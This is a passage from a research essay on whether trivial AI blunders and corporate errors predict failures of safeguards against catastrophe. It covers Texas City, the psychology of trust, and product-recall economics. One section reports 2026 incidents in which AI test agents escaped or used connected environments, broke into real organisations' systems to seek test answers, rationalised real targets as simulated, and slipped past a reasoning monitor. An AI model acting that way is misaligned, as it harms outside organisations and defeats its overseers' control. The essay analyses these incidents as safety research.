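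These findings fit with Barnett and Wang's correlations. If airlines fix what went wrong after each accident, an airline with many past accidents has also fixed many problems, so its accident count is a poor guide to its future risk. An airline that doesn't recognise its near misses is more worrying. In *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), Madsen advised airlines to look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts because they happen so often.

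### The accident triangle and Texas City

Factory managers have relied on minor accidents as a guide to major ones for much longer. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, which estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many of them concluded that preventing enough of the small accidents at the bottom would also prevent the large ones.

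The safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out in 2011 that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. Manuele and others also argued that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones, so preventing minor accidents may not prevent severe ones. Heinrich's later editions did limit the ratio to accidents of the same kind, but a triangle diagram of the ratio can easily omit that restriction.

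Suppose a refinery has 300 minor events in a year, of which 290 are slips and strains and ten are small leaks of flammable liquid. Better boots and handrails halve the slips and strains. The total falls to 155, but the risk of an explosion doesn't change because there are still ten leaks.

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former U.S. secretary of state. The panel distinguished personal safety (protecting workers from things like falls and vehicle accidents) from process safety (preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can destroy a plant).

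BP had greatly improved its personal safety, but the panel concluded that it "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too, Izundu reported. Pay reinforced the mistake, since before 2006 performance pay at BP's American refineries depended mainly on measures of personal safety, according to The Independent. Government inspectors could also miss process safety problems, because the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, concentrated on sites with high injury rates, as EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reported. OSHA had carried out only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998.

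BP had more relevant warnings. According to ISHN, a trade magazine, the panel's consultants found thinning pipes that BP had ignored and equipment tests that were overdue, and the panel found that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its American refineries. BP also tracked some measures of process safety, but the Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007) notes that the company did not understand or accept what they indicated.

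In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP had hired from Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The Chemical Safety Board found that both companies had again focused on worker injury rates, and one of its investigators saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

BP's experience suggests that an AI company's silly mistakes, or the lack of them, are a poor guide to its safeguards. A developer could train its chatbot to count letters perfectly and lock down its website without improving its filter on weapons advice, just as adding handrails doesn't fix a corroded pipe. To learn about the filter, an outsider needs to know how often it fails, how long the failures last and who notices them.

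### The security tests of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran without the full safeguards of its public products, on machines that were meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose, and OpenAI admitted five days later that the agent was its own, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

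The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and passwords, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. This was a serious security failure, but several of the human errors that let it continue were ordinary.

OpenAI had at least three chances to catch the problem early. In late May, one of its teams saw agents accessing the internet and exchanging messages when they were not supposed to do either. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal system. The security team repaired it, the tests resumed, and within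 days the agents were accessing the internet again.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the early July repair did not know how significant the agents' messages were. The security team closed a known gap and removed exposed passwords, but OpenAI did not yet understand what the messages and the internet access meant for its ability to contain the agents. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines don't learn from near misses of a kind that has not yet caused a disaster, and the early July events were a near miss of that kind. OpenAI later conceded that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and called the incident a "warning shot".

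OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. These models did not have to break out of their test environment, because a wrong setting had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the company and its outside partner, neither of which had properly checked the connections beforehand or watched the tests closely enough.

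Nobody noticed the cases for months. Anthropic found the first three in late July by searching 141,006 past test runs, and the earliest of these dated from April. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything either. The search missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January.

Anthropic's first explanation was too generous to its models. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed everything around them was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that claim in September. When its researchers replayed parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models used motivated reasoning to dismiss evidence that the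 targets were real. A company that truthfully blames a mundane error may still be leaving out much of the explanation.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if either the test environment had been offline, as intended, or the models had refused to attack anything that might be real. Considering whether the situation was real was not enough to prevent them. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise included it, while a research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and at first reached the wrong conclusion. Developers use several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing harm. If two layers each fail one time in a hundred, independently, both fail together one time in ten thousand. If a clerical error removes one layer unnoticed, the risk rises to one in a hundred,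 while everyone involved still believes it is one in ten thousand.

This is the best evidence so far for taking an AI company's clerical errors seriously, but it concerns only errors in the barrier itself. It does not show that Anthropic's leaks in March predicted the incidents, though the timing is uncomfortable. In January, a wrongly connected test had let one of Anthropic's models into outside systems, and nobody at the company knew this when it left its draft announcement open to the public. Anyone who guessed from the leak that Anthropic had other, worse settings wrong was correct, but one correct guess is weak support for a rule, and nobody counts how often AI companies get settings wrong without an incident following.

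The incidents provide even less evidence about whether product errors predict large failures. A chatbot that recommends glue on pizza or miscounts the b's in "blueberry" has misread a source or lacks a skill. The models in these tests were skilled enough to get past the barriers around them and pursued their task too persistently. Neither company's account attributes the break-ins to the weaknesses behind the viral mistakes, and anyone who had used those mistakes to predict what the models could do would have badly underestimated them.

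The tests are also an imperfect guide to the products people use. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI reported that a model's tendency to break into systems can fall more than a hundredfold in the normal ChatGPT setup. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both findings are the companies' own. But a new Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated too.

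### Four questions to ask about a failure

An observer can use these questions to judge whether an embarrassing failure is evidence about the safeguards against catastrophe. The more of them the observer answers yes to, the higher the likelihood ratio should be.

- **Was the same team responsible, or one working under the same rules?** The people who publish a company's web pages may never touch the systems that protect its models. Outsiders can rarely tell, so a company that wants them to believe in the separation has to describe it. Using a contractor doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic was still responsible for checking the environment that its partner had built.
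- **Did the failure involve the same mechanism as the safeguard?** The near misses in Washington passed this test and BP's injury rates failed it. Among AI failures, the gap that Anthropic left in its weapons filter for eleven months passes, and a miscounted letter does not.
- **Was it the same kind of mistake?** Two systems can have nothing in common technically and still fail because somebody assumed that a setting was right and nobody checked. The exposed drafts and the connected test environment are alike in this way. This is weaker evidence than a common mechanism, because almost every organisation makes mistakes of this kind sometimes.
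- **Did it happen again after the company had fixed it, or promised to?** A first failure shows that a weakness existed, while a repeat shows that the company did not understand the weakness or did not care enough about it. OpenAI's repair in early July lasted only days, and Anthropic's source code leaked twice.

The last question is often the easiest for outsiders to answer, because they need only dates and the company's own statements. A company can also use it to earn back trust, since a fix that holds for years is evidence too. The first question is the hardest, and most people who see a screenshot of a ridiculous answer will not ask any of the four.

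## How do people generalise from one AI failure?

People who see an AI give a ridiculous answer have to guess how much that mistake reveals about everything else the AI, or its developer, does. Much of the research on such guesses goes back to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than a human, which they called algorithm aversion. Each algorithm they studied did one job, but a chatbot does thousands, so people who see it fail at one must also decide what to expect from it at the others, and perhaps from other companies' chatbots.

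### Why an easy mistake looks so bad

Among people, a mistake on an easy problem is much better evidence of low ability than a mistake on a hard one. Suppose a strong pupil gets an easy sum wrong 2% of the time and a weak pupil 20%. A wrong answer is then ten times as likely to come from the weak pupil. On a hard problem, the strong pupil might fail 60% of the time and the weak one 90%, so a wrong answer is only 1.5 times as likely to come from the weak pupil.

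Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply this reasoning to AI, where it often fails. They call the habit human projection, and describe it with a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. An observer with a λ of 0 knows which tasks are hard for AI, while one with a λ of 1 assumes they are the same tasks that are hard for people. In the model, the observer also assumes that the AI has a single level of ability. Both assumptions are unreliable because AI capabilities are jagged.

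To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. When they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023, it got 82% right. It failed about as often on the easy problems as on the hard ones, so a problem's difficulty for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

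Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder. The researchers asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do and 911 to predict how ChatGPT would do, and paid them for accuracy. When a problem's difficulty rose by 10 percentage points, confidence in the human fell by 6.7 points and confidence in ChatGPT by 3.2. People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. The smaller drop for ChatGPT doesn't prove that people apply human difficulty to AI only in part. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, confidence in the human fell at almost the same rate as confidence in ChatGPT, so people may simply expect machines to be good at mathematics.

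Those are expectations before any failure. In the next stage, with slightly different samples of 231 and 809, participants saw the result of one problem and then revised their prediction for another, harder one. Confidence fell further after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. About 9% of people got the easy problems wrong, compared with 77% for the hard ones. For that difference in difficulty, the estimates imply that confidence in ChatGPT fell about 5 points more after the easy failure than after the hard one, compared with about 11 points more for a human.

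The effect is therefore modest, and task difficulty mattered more when the AI succeeded. By the same calculation, solving a problem that 87% of people got wrong raised confidence in ChatGPT by about 13 points more than solving one that 7% got wrong. If people react similarly to today's models, news that an AI has proved a famous theorem could raise their estimate of its abilities more than news that it miscounted the letters in a word lowers it. However, school mathematics is a narrow basis for this prediction.

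### Useless answers about car seats

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, rather than writing its own, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. For example, one user asked which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back would be unhelpful, as would advice on the best brand of baby food, but a person might conceivably think the question was about installation, while hardly anyone would think it was about baby food.

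The researchers found five pairs of real failures like this. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but one a much more reasonable misunderstanding than the other. Then 905 parents and expectant parents each read three conversations in which Dewey gave a useful answer, followed by two in which it failed. Of these participants, 451 read the more reasonable failures and 454 read the less reasonable ones.

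Both groups lost confidence, but those who saw the less reasonable failures had an 80% larger drop in expected accuracy and a 75% larger drop in trust. At the end, everyone could choose a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence.

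Dreyfuss and Raux regard the additional loss of trust as a mistake, since most of Dewey's answers were very useful and its odd errors came from software that measures similarity differently from people. That is a fair assessment of Dewey, but a bizarre error is sometimes more informative than an ordinary one. When Google's AI Overviews recommended glue on pizza, users learned that the system could present a joke as advice, which could happen with any question that people joke about online. How much a strange answer should count depends on its cause, which a screenshot rarely shows.

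Companies may encourage projection by making their AI seem human. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux introduced the same AI to 59 people as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and to 58 people as a "black box". Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either the AI or a human and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI.

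After all that practice, 73% of the black-box group chose the best policy, compared with 55% of the Morgan group. In the Morgan group, 34% made the mistake of handing everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. These groups are small, and in an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box description made people less likely to hand everything to the AI but no more likely to choose the best policy. Still, the experiment illustrates how projection can produce too much trust as well as too little. People who saw Morgan beat humans at hard problems seem to have assumed that it would also beat them at easy ones. The capability inference runs the other way, from failure at something easy to failure at everything hard, including the tasks that would make an AI dangerous.

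### When easy mistakes did no extra damage

If human projection were strong everywhere, mistakes on easy tasks should also make people less willing to pay for an AI tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the researchers arranged for these to be either the simplest or the most complex.

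Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it got right. The researchers drew a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth to you. Someone who expects the tool to be right 60% of the time, and doesn't mind risk, should bid 30 cents.

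| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One | $0.27 |
| Three | $0.24 |
| Five | $0.21 |

More errors lowered the bids, as expected. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen it fail on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had predicted a larger difference, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results.

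Even the number of errors had a small effect. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per use, and one that succeeds five times in ten is worth 25 cents, yet bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had reasons to bid cautiously, since they had to write their own instructions and could lose money, but they don't seem to abandon a tool at the first mistake.

In the survey, participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task. Their ratings changed less favourably if they had seen easy mistakes than if they had seen hard ones (p = 0.036). This evidence is weak, because the test looked for a difference in only one direction, and a two-sided test would have missed the usual 5% threshold. The statements were about AI in general, whereas the bids were about one tool, so easy mistakes may damage the reputation of AI without making people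 much less willing to use a particular tool.

### Why the results differ

The two papers measured different things, and a person can think less of a tool and still pay 23 cents for it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that their bidding method may partly explain why they found no effect. Their study was also designed to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it would probably have missed a true difference of 2 or 3 cents. That difference would be up to half as large as the effect of seeing five errors instead of one.

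The mistakes also differed. Answering a question about car seats with baby food is bizarre, while botching a diagram with three boxes is failing at something simple. People may react more to how strange a mistake is than to how easy the task was. The type of error matters in other ways too. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people who considered hypothetical mistakes were more willing to use a chatbot again after a factual error than after a biased answer or a hallucination.

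Anthis and colleagues propose another explanation, which is that their participants could easily see where the tool failed. The diagrams appeared in order of complexity, so the failures were grouped together, and a summary followed. Someone who has learned that a tool fails on simple diagrams can avoid using it for those. They might bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, so their average bid would hardly change. A calculator is nothing like a human, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. Parents who read about Dewey's failures could not tell which questions it would misunderstand next.

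Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy mistakes bid less than those who saw five hard ones. Those who saw the easy mistakes also bid about 9 cents less than people who followed AI news more often and saw the same mistakes. Anthis and colleagues found this by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs replicating. If the result holds up, easy mistakes most affect people who know least about AI's uneven abilities, and many of them may hear about AI only when something goes viral.

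These explanations are compatible, and the results differ less than they first appear to. Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment found only a small penalty for failures on easy problems. The large effects came from answers that seemed absurd in ways that followed no visible pattern. Viral blunders usually have both features.

### From one task to the next

These experiments used the same kind of task before and after the failure. For safeguards, the more relevant case is an AI that fails at one job and then has to be trusted with a different one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with one simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, in random order. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each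 task had ten questions, and after each one participants estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

People carried part of their impression of the assistant into the next task. A participant who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher than another's started the next task 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, someone whose confidence falls by 20 points over grammar mistakes would begin travel planning 6 to 8 points less confident. The assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task did not help to predict people's starting belief once the researchers accounted for their impression of it.

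Some of this correlation could come from people who rate every system generously, but the researchers allowed for stable differences between participants, and adding measures of AI literacy and thinking style hardly changed the estimate. Their view that any carryover between unrelated tasks is irrational is too strict, because participants knew that the same assistant was doing all three tasks, and a model that is good at one thing is often good at others. Carrying over a third of an impression might be about right for a real chatbot, though it was a poor guide to the artificial one in this study.

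Within each task, people changed their minds in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required given what they had said beforehand about how a right or wrong answer would affect them. This fits the small changes in the bids for the diagram tool. Both experiments, however, gave people a series of results that included successes. Neither tested how much people change their minds when they see only a screenshot of a chatbot's worst answer.

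### From one AI to all of them

A failure at one company can also count against another company's AI. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports the largest set of experiments on this, with 13 studies and 3,724 participants. Most of the studies concerned government decisions, such as who qualifies for unemployment or disability benefits. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person in one state had made serious mistakes, then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would make such mistakes in a different state. People generalised more from the algorithm than from the person, an effect Longoni and colleagues call algorithmic transference.

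In one study, researchers told 502 people that most of the unemployment benefits calculated by either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had been wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the chance of wrong calculations in Arkansas at 5.44 for another algorithm and 4.77 for another person. The gap is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.55), conventionally a medium effect. The researchers had told everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate on average, so that participants would not assume different error rates for algorithms and people.

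The same participants rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this work were to one another. They rated algorithms as more similar (5.60) than people (4.46), and this perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected failure. Participants who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised just as much as those who did badly, and a separate study found the effect among people who worked or had trained in technology.

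A correlation between two ratings cannot prove that one causes the other, so the next study directly changed how similar participants thought the algorithms were. Some participants read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. Without this information, the expected failure ratings were 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. With it, they were 4.64 and 4.45, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. This is better evidence that seeing AI systems as alike causes the spillover, although the text stressed the differences so strongly that participants could easily guess what the researchers expected of them.

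Human oversight also removed the effect. After reading about Michigan's failed algorithm, participants rated the chance of wrong calculations in Ohio at 5.39 if an algorithm would make the final decision, but at 4.30 if it would only assist the person making that decision. Participants who read about a person's failure and judged another person gave 4.60. Longoni and colleagues conclude that oversight stops people from grouping the new system with the failed one. A simpler possibility is that people expect a human to catch the algorithm's errors. Oversight would then make the new system look safer without changing what people concluded from the old failure.

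Another of their studies described the same scandal as the fault of an algorithm, a person or a brand, then asked about another algorithm, person or brand. The ratings were 5.14 for the other algorithm, 4.46 for the other person and 4.21 for the other brand. If this applies to AI companies, a chatbot's silly answer would affect views of rival chatbots more than a packaging mistake by one company's staff would affect views of rival companies. Nobody has tested that with real AI developers, though spillover between firms outside AI has been studied extensively.

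These comparisons are all between an algorithm's failure and a human's. They don't include people who read about no failure, so we can't tell from them how much a single failure changed anyone's opinion of the next algorithm. The failures were also much more serious than miscounting the letters in a word. One of the news stories described a disabled woman who had lost 24 hours of home care a week.

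Whether algorithmic transference is a mistake depends on how alike the systems are. Benefits software from different contractors may have little in common, but current chatbots have a good deal in common. Someone who saw one of the original four fail the car wash question and expected the others to fail too would have been right. But companies choose their own filters, monitoring and release rules, so a shared weakness in reasoning is little evidence of whether one company's weapons filter works as well as another's.

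### One AI that misbehaves

People also generalise about character. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) described an office assistant that downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In other versions, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did its job. The assistant was a chatbot in half of the stories and a human in the other half.

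In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the sabotage made people think worse of the whole group, whether the culprit was a chatbot or a human. Ratings of how prone chatbot assistants in general are to immoral acts rose from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of human assistants rose from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between those two increases was not statistically significant, which conflicts with Longoni and colleagues' results. Manoli and colleagues suggest that personal assistants are a narrow enough category for people to see the human ones as alike too.

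The second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". This time, participants counted the sabotage against all AIs but not against all humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, which is slightly unfair to the participants. People have met thousands of humans and know that one office saboteur is not typical. Most have much less experience of AIs, so a single example should count for more.

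Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied the same sort of spillover with algorithms that performed badly but did nothing immoral. According to Biswas and colleagues, people who had used several algorithms and seen one perform poorly became less willing to use unrelated ones. Spillover between AI systems therefore does not depend on immoral behaviour. But a trivial failure usually suggests a competence violation, and the sabotage story is closer to an integrity violation. Its results may therefore be a better guide to how people react when an AI deceives them than when it makes a spelling mistake.

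### The missing experiment on safeguards

Most of these studies used AI that is now obsolete, or no real AI at all. ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old. *Algorithmic Transference* first appeared in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the saboteur in *The AI Double Standard* was fictional. The two experiments from 2026 also controlled the AI's errors artificially. This matters less than it would in a test of what AI can do, because these studies are about how people react. But people's expectations have changed along with the models. Someone used to a chatbot that almost always gets easy questions right might be more shocked by a blunder than a user in 2023, or might have seen enough odd blunders not to be bothered.

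A bigger problem is that the researchers measured expected accuracy, willingness to use or pay for a tool, and moral judgements, but not confidence in safeguards against catastrophe. Another study by Longoni and colleagues comes closest, because it at least measured trust in an organisation responsible for safety. After a police department's algorithm for preventing child abuse had failed, participants rated their trust in a different department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7, compared with 4.02 when both departments relied on a person.

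Since a loss of trust can go with either more or less worry about catastrophe, an experiment would have to ask about capability and safeguards separately. It could borrow its basic design from Dreyfuss and Raux. Participants would first read a short description of an AI developer and its safety assurance, and then give three probabilities: that its AI could help cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, that its safeguards would prevent this, and that the company is telling the truth about both. Each would then read one randomly chosen news story of the same length and answer the questions again. The two inferences predict different changes:

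| News story | Belief that the AI could be dangerous | Belief that the safeguards would hold |
|---|---|---|
| The company opens a new office | No change | No change |
| Its chatbot miscounts the letters in a word | Falls, if people make the capability inference | Falls, if people make the control inference |
| It leaks its own source code | Little change | Falls, if people make the control inference |
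| Its filter on weapons advice had a gap for months | Little change | Falls |
| Its AI proves a famous theorem | Rises | Uncertain |

The office story shows how much answers drift when people are asked twice. The filter story serves as a comparison for the others because it describes a failure of the safeguard itself. If a miscounted letter lowered belief in the safeguards as much as a broken weapons filter did, people would be ignoring the difference between the two failures. Asking the same questions about a second developer that had done nothing wrong would measure how much one developer's failure affects trust in another.

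Participants should also say how likely the event in the story would be in a given year if the safeguards were sound, and how likely if they were weak. Biswas and colleagues used similar what-if questions to work out how much each person should change their belief. Suppose a participant's answers imply that their confidence in the safeguards should fall from 70% to 44% after a leak, as in the earlier example. If it falls to 20%, they have overreacted by their own standards, and if it falls only to 65%, they have underreacted. Without these questions, researchers could not distinguish a person who reasons badly from one who reasons well but thinks careless companies are careless about everything.

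The study would need about 1,090 people per story to have the customary 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 3 points between two stories, if answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. Adjusting for people's first answers could roughly halve that number, bringing the total for five stories to about 2,800, provided that first and second answers are strongly correlated. The researchers would also need to report how many people moved each way, because the average may not change at all if a miscounted letter makes a third of people less worried and another third more worried.

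Asking for probabilities before participants read the story prompts them to think about safeguards when they might otherwise have just laughed, so half of them could answer only afterward. Accuracy is harder to reward than in a mathematics quiz, because the researchers can't wait for a catastrophe before paying participants. They could instead pay for correct predictions about a related question that will be resolved, such as whether outside testers will get past the company's weapons filter within six months. They should also ask everyone again a few weeks later, when most participants will have forgotten the story.

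## What did recalls, air accidents and technology scandals do to trust?

Economists have decades of data on how buyers and investors react to product failures, including sales, bookings and share prices. The data show what people did with their own money, which is very different from whether they believe in AI safeguards. The company responsible usually lost some business, often for only a few months. Its competitors lost business in some cases and gained it in others, and the reasons for this difference matter most for AI.

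### Lead paint on toys

In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 82 toy recalls, up from 38 the year before. Just over half were for lead. Lead damages young children's brains, but the damage appears years later, so parents learned of the danger from the news rather than by seeing a child injured. In this respect the recalls are more like an AI company's leak than a plane crash is, although the toys did endanger children.

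*Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) used a consumer panel's records of toys bought for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007. Shops remove recalled toys from sale, and 78% of the toys recalled in 2007 had already left the shelves. Any fall in sales was therefore almost entirely spillover to toys that had not been recalled.

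Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer of these toys at Christmas 2007 than in earlier years. That is a large spillover, but the estimate is uncertain. Across the whole market, sales fell by 25% from the previous Christmas after adjusting for sales earlier in each year, but by only 13% without that adjustment. The recalls also affected the whole market at once, leaving no unaffected toys for comparison. Freedman and colleagues doubt that the economy caused the drop, because book sales held steady and video game sales rose by 43%. But some parents may have bought video games instead of toys.

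The differences between toys are more informative. The two best-known recalls were of Thomas the Tank Engine trains, made by RC2, and Dora the Explorer figures, made by Mattel.

| Toys | Change in Christmas sales, 2006 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| RC2's Thomas vehicles (the recalled type) | −58.5% |
| Other companies' Thomas vehicles | −42.9% |
| Other companies' toys that were neither Thomas toys nor vehicles | −21% |
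| Mattel's Dora figures and playsets (the recalled type) | −53% |
| Other companies' Dora toys of other types | more than +40% |

Most Thomas toys are trains or parts of a train set, so a parent could easily confuse a recalled toy with a safe one. Dora toys include umbrellas and a toy kitchen, and parents who avoided the figures seem to have bought these instead. Freedman and colleagues consider this pattern broadly consistent with reasonable inferences about safety.

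Parents did not avoid a manufacturer's other types of toy after a recall. Mattel had twelve recalls in 2007, yet its sales of infant and preschool toys fell by 18%, less than the market as a whole. Perhaps parents reasoned that lead on a figurine was weak evidence about the safety of a plastic rattle. They may also not have known that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys. AI developers can't rely on people not knowing who made a product, because their names are usually in the headline.

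When a toy recall drew more than 100 news stories in a month, the manufacturer's sales of that type of toy fell by about 35%, while recalls with fewer than ten stories had no detectable effect. However, all the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so the effect of publicity is hard to separate from other effects specific to that company.

In a Harris poll that October, 45% of American adults said they would avoid toys from China, but the sales records show no sign that they did. Toys made elsewhere had between 2.5% and 4.9% of the market throughout the three years, and their share in 2007 was near the bottom of that range. Almost every toy on sale came from China, so parents who distrusted Chinese toys had little else to buy. A poll could likewise measure distrust of AI companies accurately but be a poor predictor of what people will use.

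### Car recalls and competitors' denials

Freedman and colleagues note that research from the early 1980s found a similar pattern for cars. A recall reduced demand for the recalled model and for similar-sized cars from other manufacturers, but not for the recalling manufacturer's other cars.

Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, studied online comments about 48 car models from four brands during a series of recalls. They found that negative comments about one model led to more negative comments about others. The recalls included Toyota's in 2009 and 2010, which followed fatal crashes in which cars had accelerated out of control.

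According to the American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*, other brands shared in 67% to 74% of the effect of negative comments. When concerns about a rival's model rose 1%, a car model lost $3.8 million a month in sales. Negative effects were most likely to spread from dominant brands and between brands from the same country, while the nearest rival from a different country could gain sales. The method shows that complaints about one model tended to come before complaints about another, but it can't fully exclude a common cause, such as a television report that made drivers nervous about cars in general.

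*When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on how a scandal at one brand changes beliefs about its competitors. Scandals spread more easily when the brand was typical of its category and the fault concerned something people associate with the whole category. Denying the same problem helped a competitor if people already suspected it, but backfired if they didn't, presumably by giving them the idea. An AI company takes the same risk if it responds to a rival's leak by announcing that its own code is secure. Because the experiments measured beliefs rather than purchases, they are more relevant than the sales figures to the question about safeguards, though they are weaker evidence of what people do.

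### Passengers after a crash

Passengers usually return quickly after a plane crash. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand for US airlines after fatal accidents with the demand expected had the accidents not happened. It found little or no effect before the government deregulated the industry in 1978.

Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, gives their figures for the later period. After 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, the airline involved lost an average of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic over four months, or about 1% of a year's traffic. Even that estimate is at best marginally statistically significant. Across 62 accidents since 1962 with passengers on board, the airline's share price fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day.

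Share prices reflect expected profits, which depend on more than trust. In other research that Rose reviews, higher insurance premiums account for a third to a half of the share price losses after crashes blamed on pilots. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* reports a stronger reaction from passengers in Taiwan between 1981 and 1999. Airlines there lost about 22% of their monthly demand for two and a half months after a crash, or 4% to 5% of a year's traffic.

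Passengers sometimes avoid a type of aircraft instead of an airline. In July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, after its hydraulic system failed, and more than 100 people died. Travel agents' records for 14 routes show that about one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided the aircraft in the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings had recovered to within 10% of their earlier level.

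Borenstein and Zimmerman found that an airline's crash had almost no effect on its rivals. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, got a clearer result by comparing rivals according to how much their markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. Passengers switching airlines should benefit the closest competitors most, while fear of flying should hurt every airline. Share prices showed evidence of both effects, which can cancel out in an average.

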